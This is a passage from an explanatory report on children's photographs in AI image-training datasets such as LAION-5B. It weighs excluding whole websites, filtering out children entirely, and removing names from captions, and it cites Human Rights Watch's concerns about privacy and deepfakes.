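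Excluding whole websites avoids these difficulties because the developer does not have to examine any faces, but it misses photographs of children that adults post on other sites. Based on the counts in Hong and colleagues' audit, excluding COPPA-certified sites would have removed at most about one in 440 of the young children's faces that CommonPool's blurring missed. Certified sites are only a small part of the web for children. Following the EDPB's advice to exclude sites used mainly by minors would exclude more, such as a social network for teenagers. Neither approach would exclude family blogs, school pages or photographers' websites, where Human Rights Watch found many of its examples.

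### The case for leaving children out

Human Rights Watch wants governments to prohibit the scraping of children's data into AI systems. Children cannot object for themselves, and the adults who post their pictures rarely know about the datasets. A child also lives with the consequences for longer, since a three-year-old's name and preschool may stay in copies of a dataset for the rest of his life.

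Human Rights Watch also points to sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images made with AI. At least 85 girls in Brazil reported that classmates had made such images of them, and about 50 girls from Melbourne reported similar abuse. The abusers took the pictures from the girls' social media profiles, so removing the girls from LAION-5B would not have protected them. The organisation argues that training on photographs of real children enables a model to imitate any child from a few pictures, or even one. If that is right, deleting individual children's photographs on request does little against this abuse, and only a much broader exclusion of children's photographs from training data would help.

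The loss of data would probably be tolerable. LAION's stricter version of the new dataset leaves out about 176 million entries, or 3% of the original, mostly because a filter flagged them as likely to be sexual or otherwise unsuitable. LAION still considers that version good enough for research.

Losing children as subject matter would do more harm. A model trained without pictures of children cannot describe a family photograph to a blind grandparent or help a doctor recognise a rash on an infant. Software that looks for abuse images has to tell children from adults. Collections of historical and news photographs would be less complete, and an age filter with a high cut-off would also remove pictures of many young adults. The pictures a filter removed would form a large collection of children's images, which the developer would have to delete quickly and keep anyone from accessing until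 then.

A narrower rule could exclude children's photographs from the training data of models that generate realistic images of people, where the risk of abuse is greatest, but allow them for models that only describe or classify pictures. This would be hard to enforce for a public dataset, because its publisher does not control what people train on it.

Developers can often remove a child's identity from captions and text and keep the rest. The parent of the girl with epilepsy wrote the post to help other families. A model can learn from it what a seizure looks like without her name, and that may help some of them. Software that replaces names with placeholders would have removed the names of the two boys in Perth, though not necessarily the name of their preschool. Such software will miss some names, and a rare illness in a small town can identify a child without a name.
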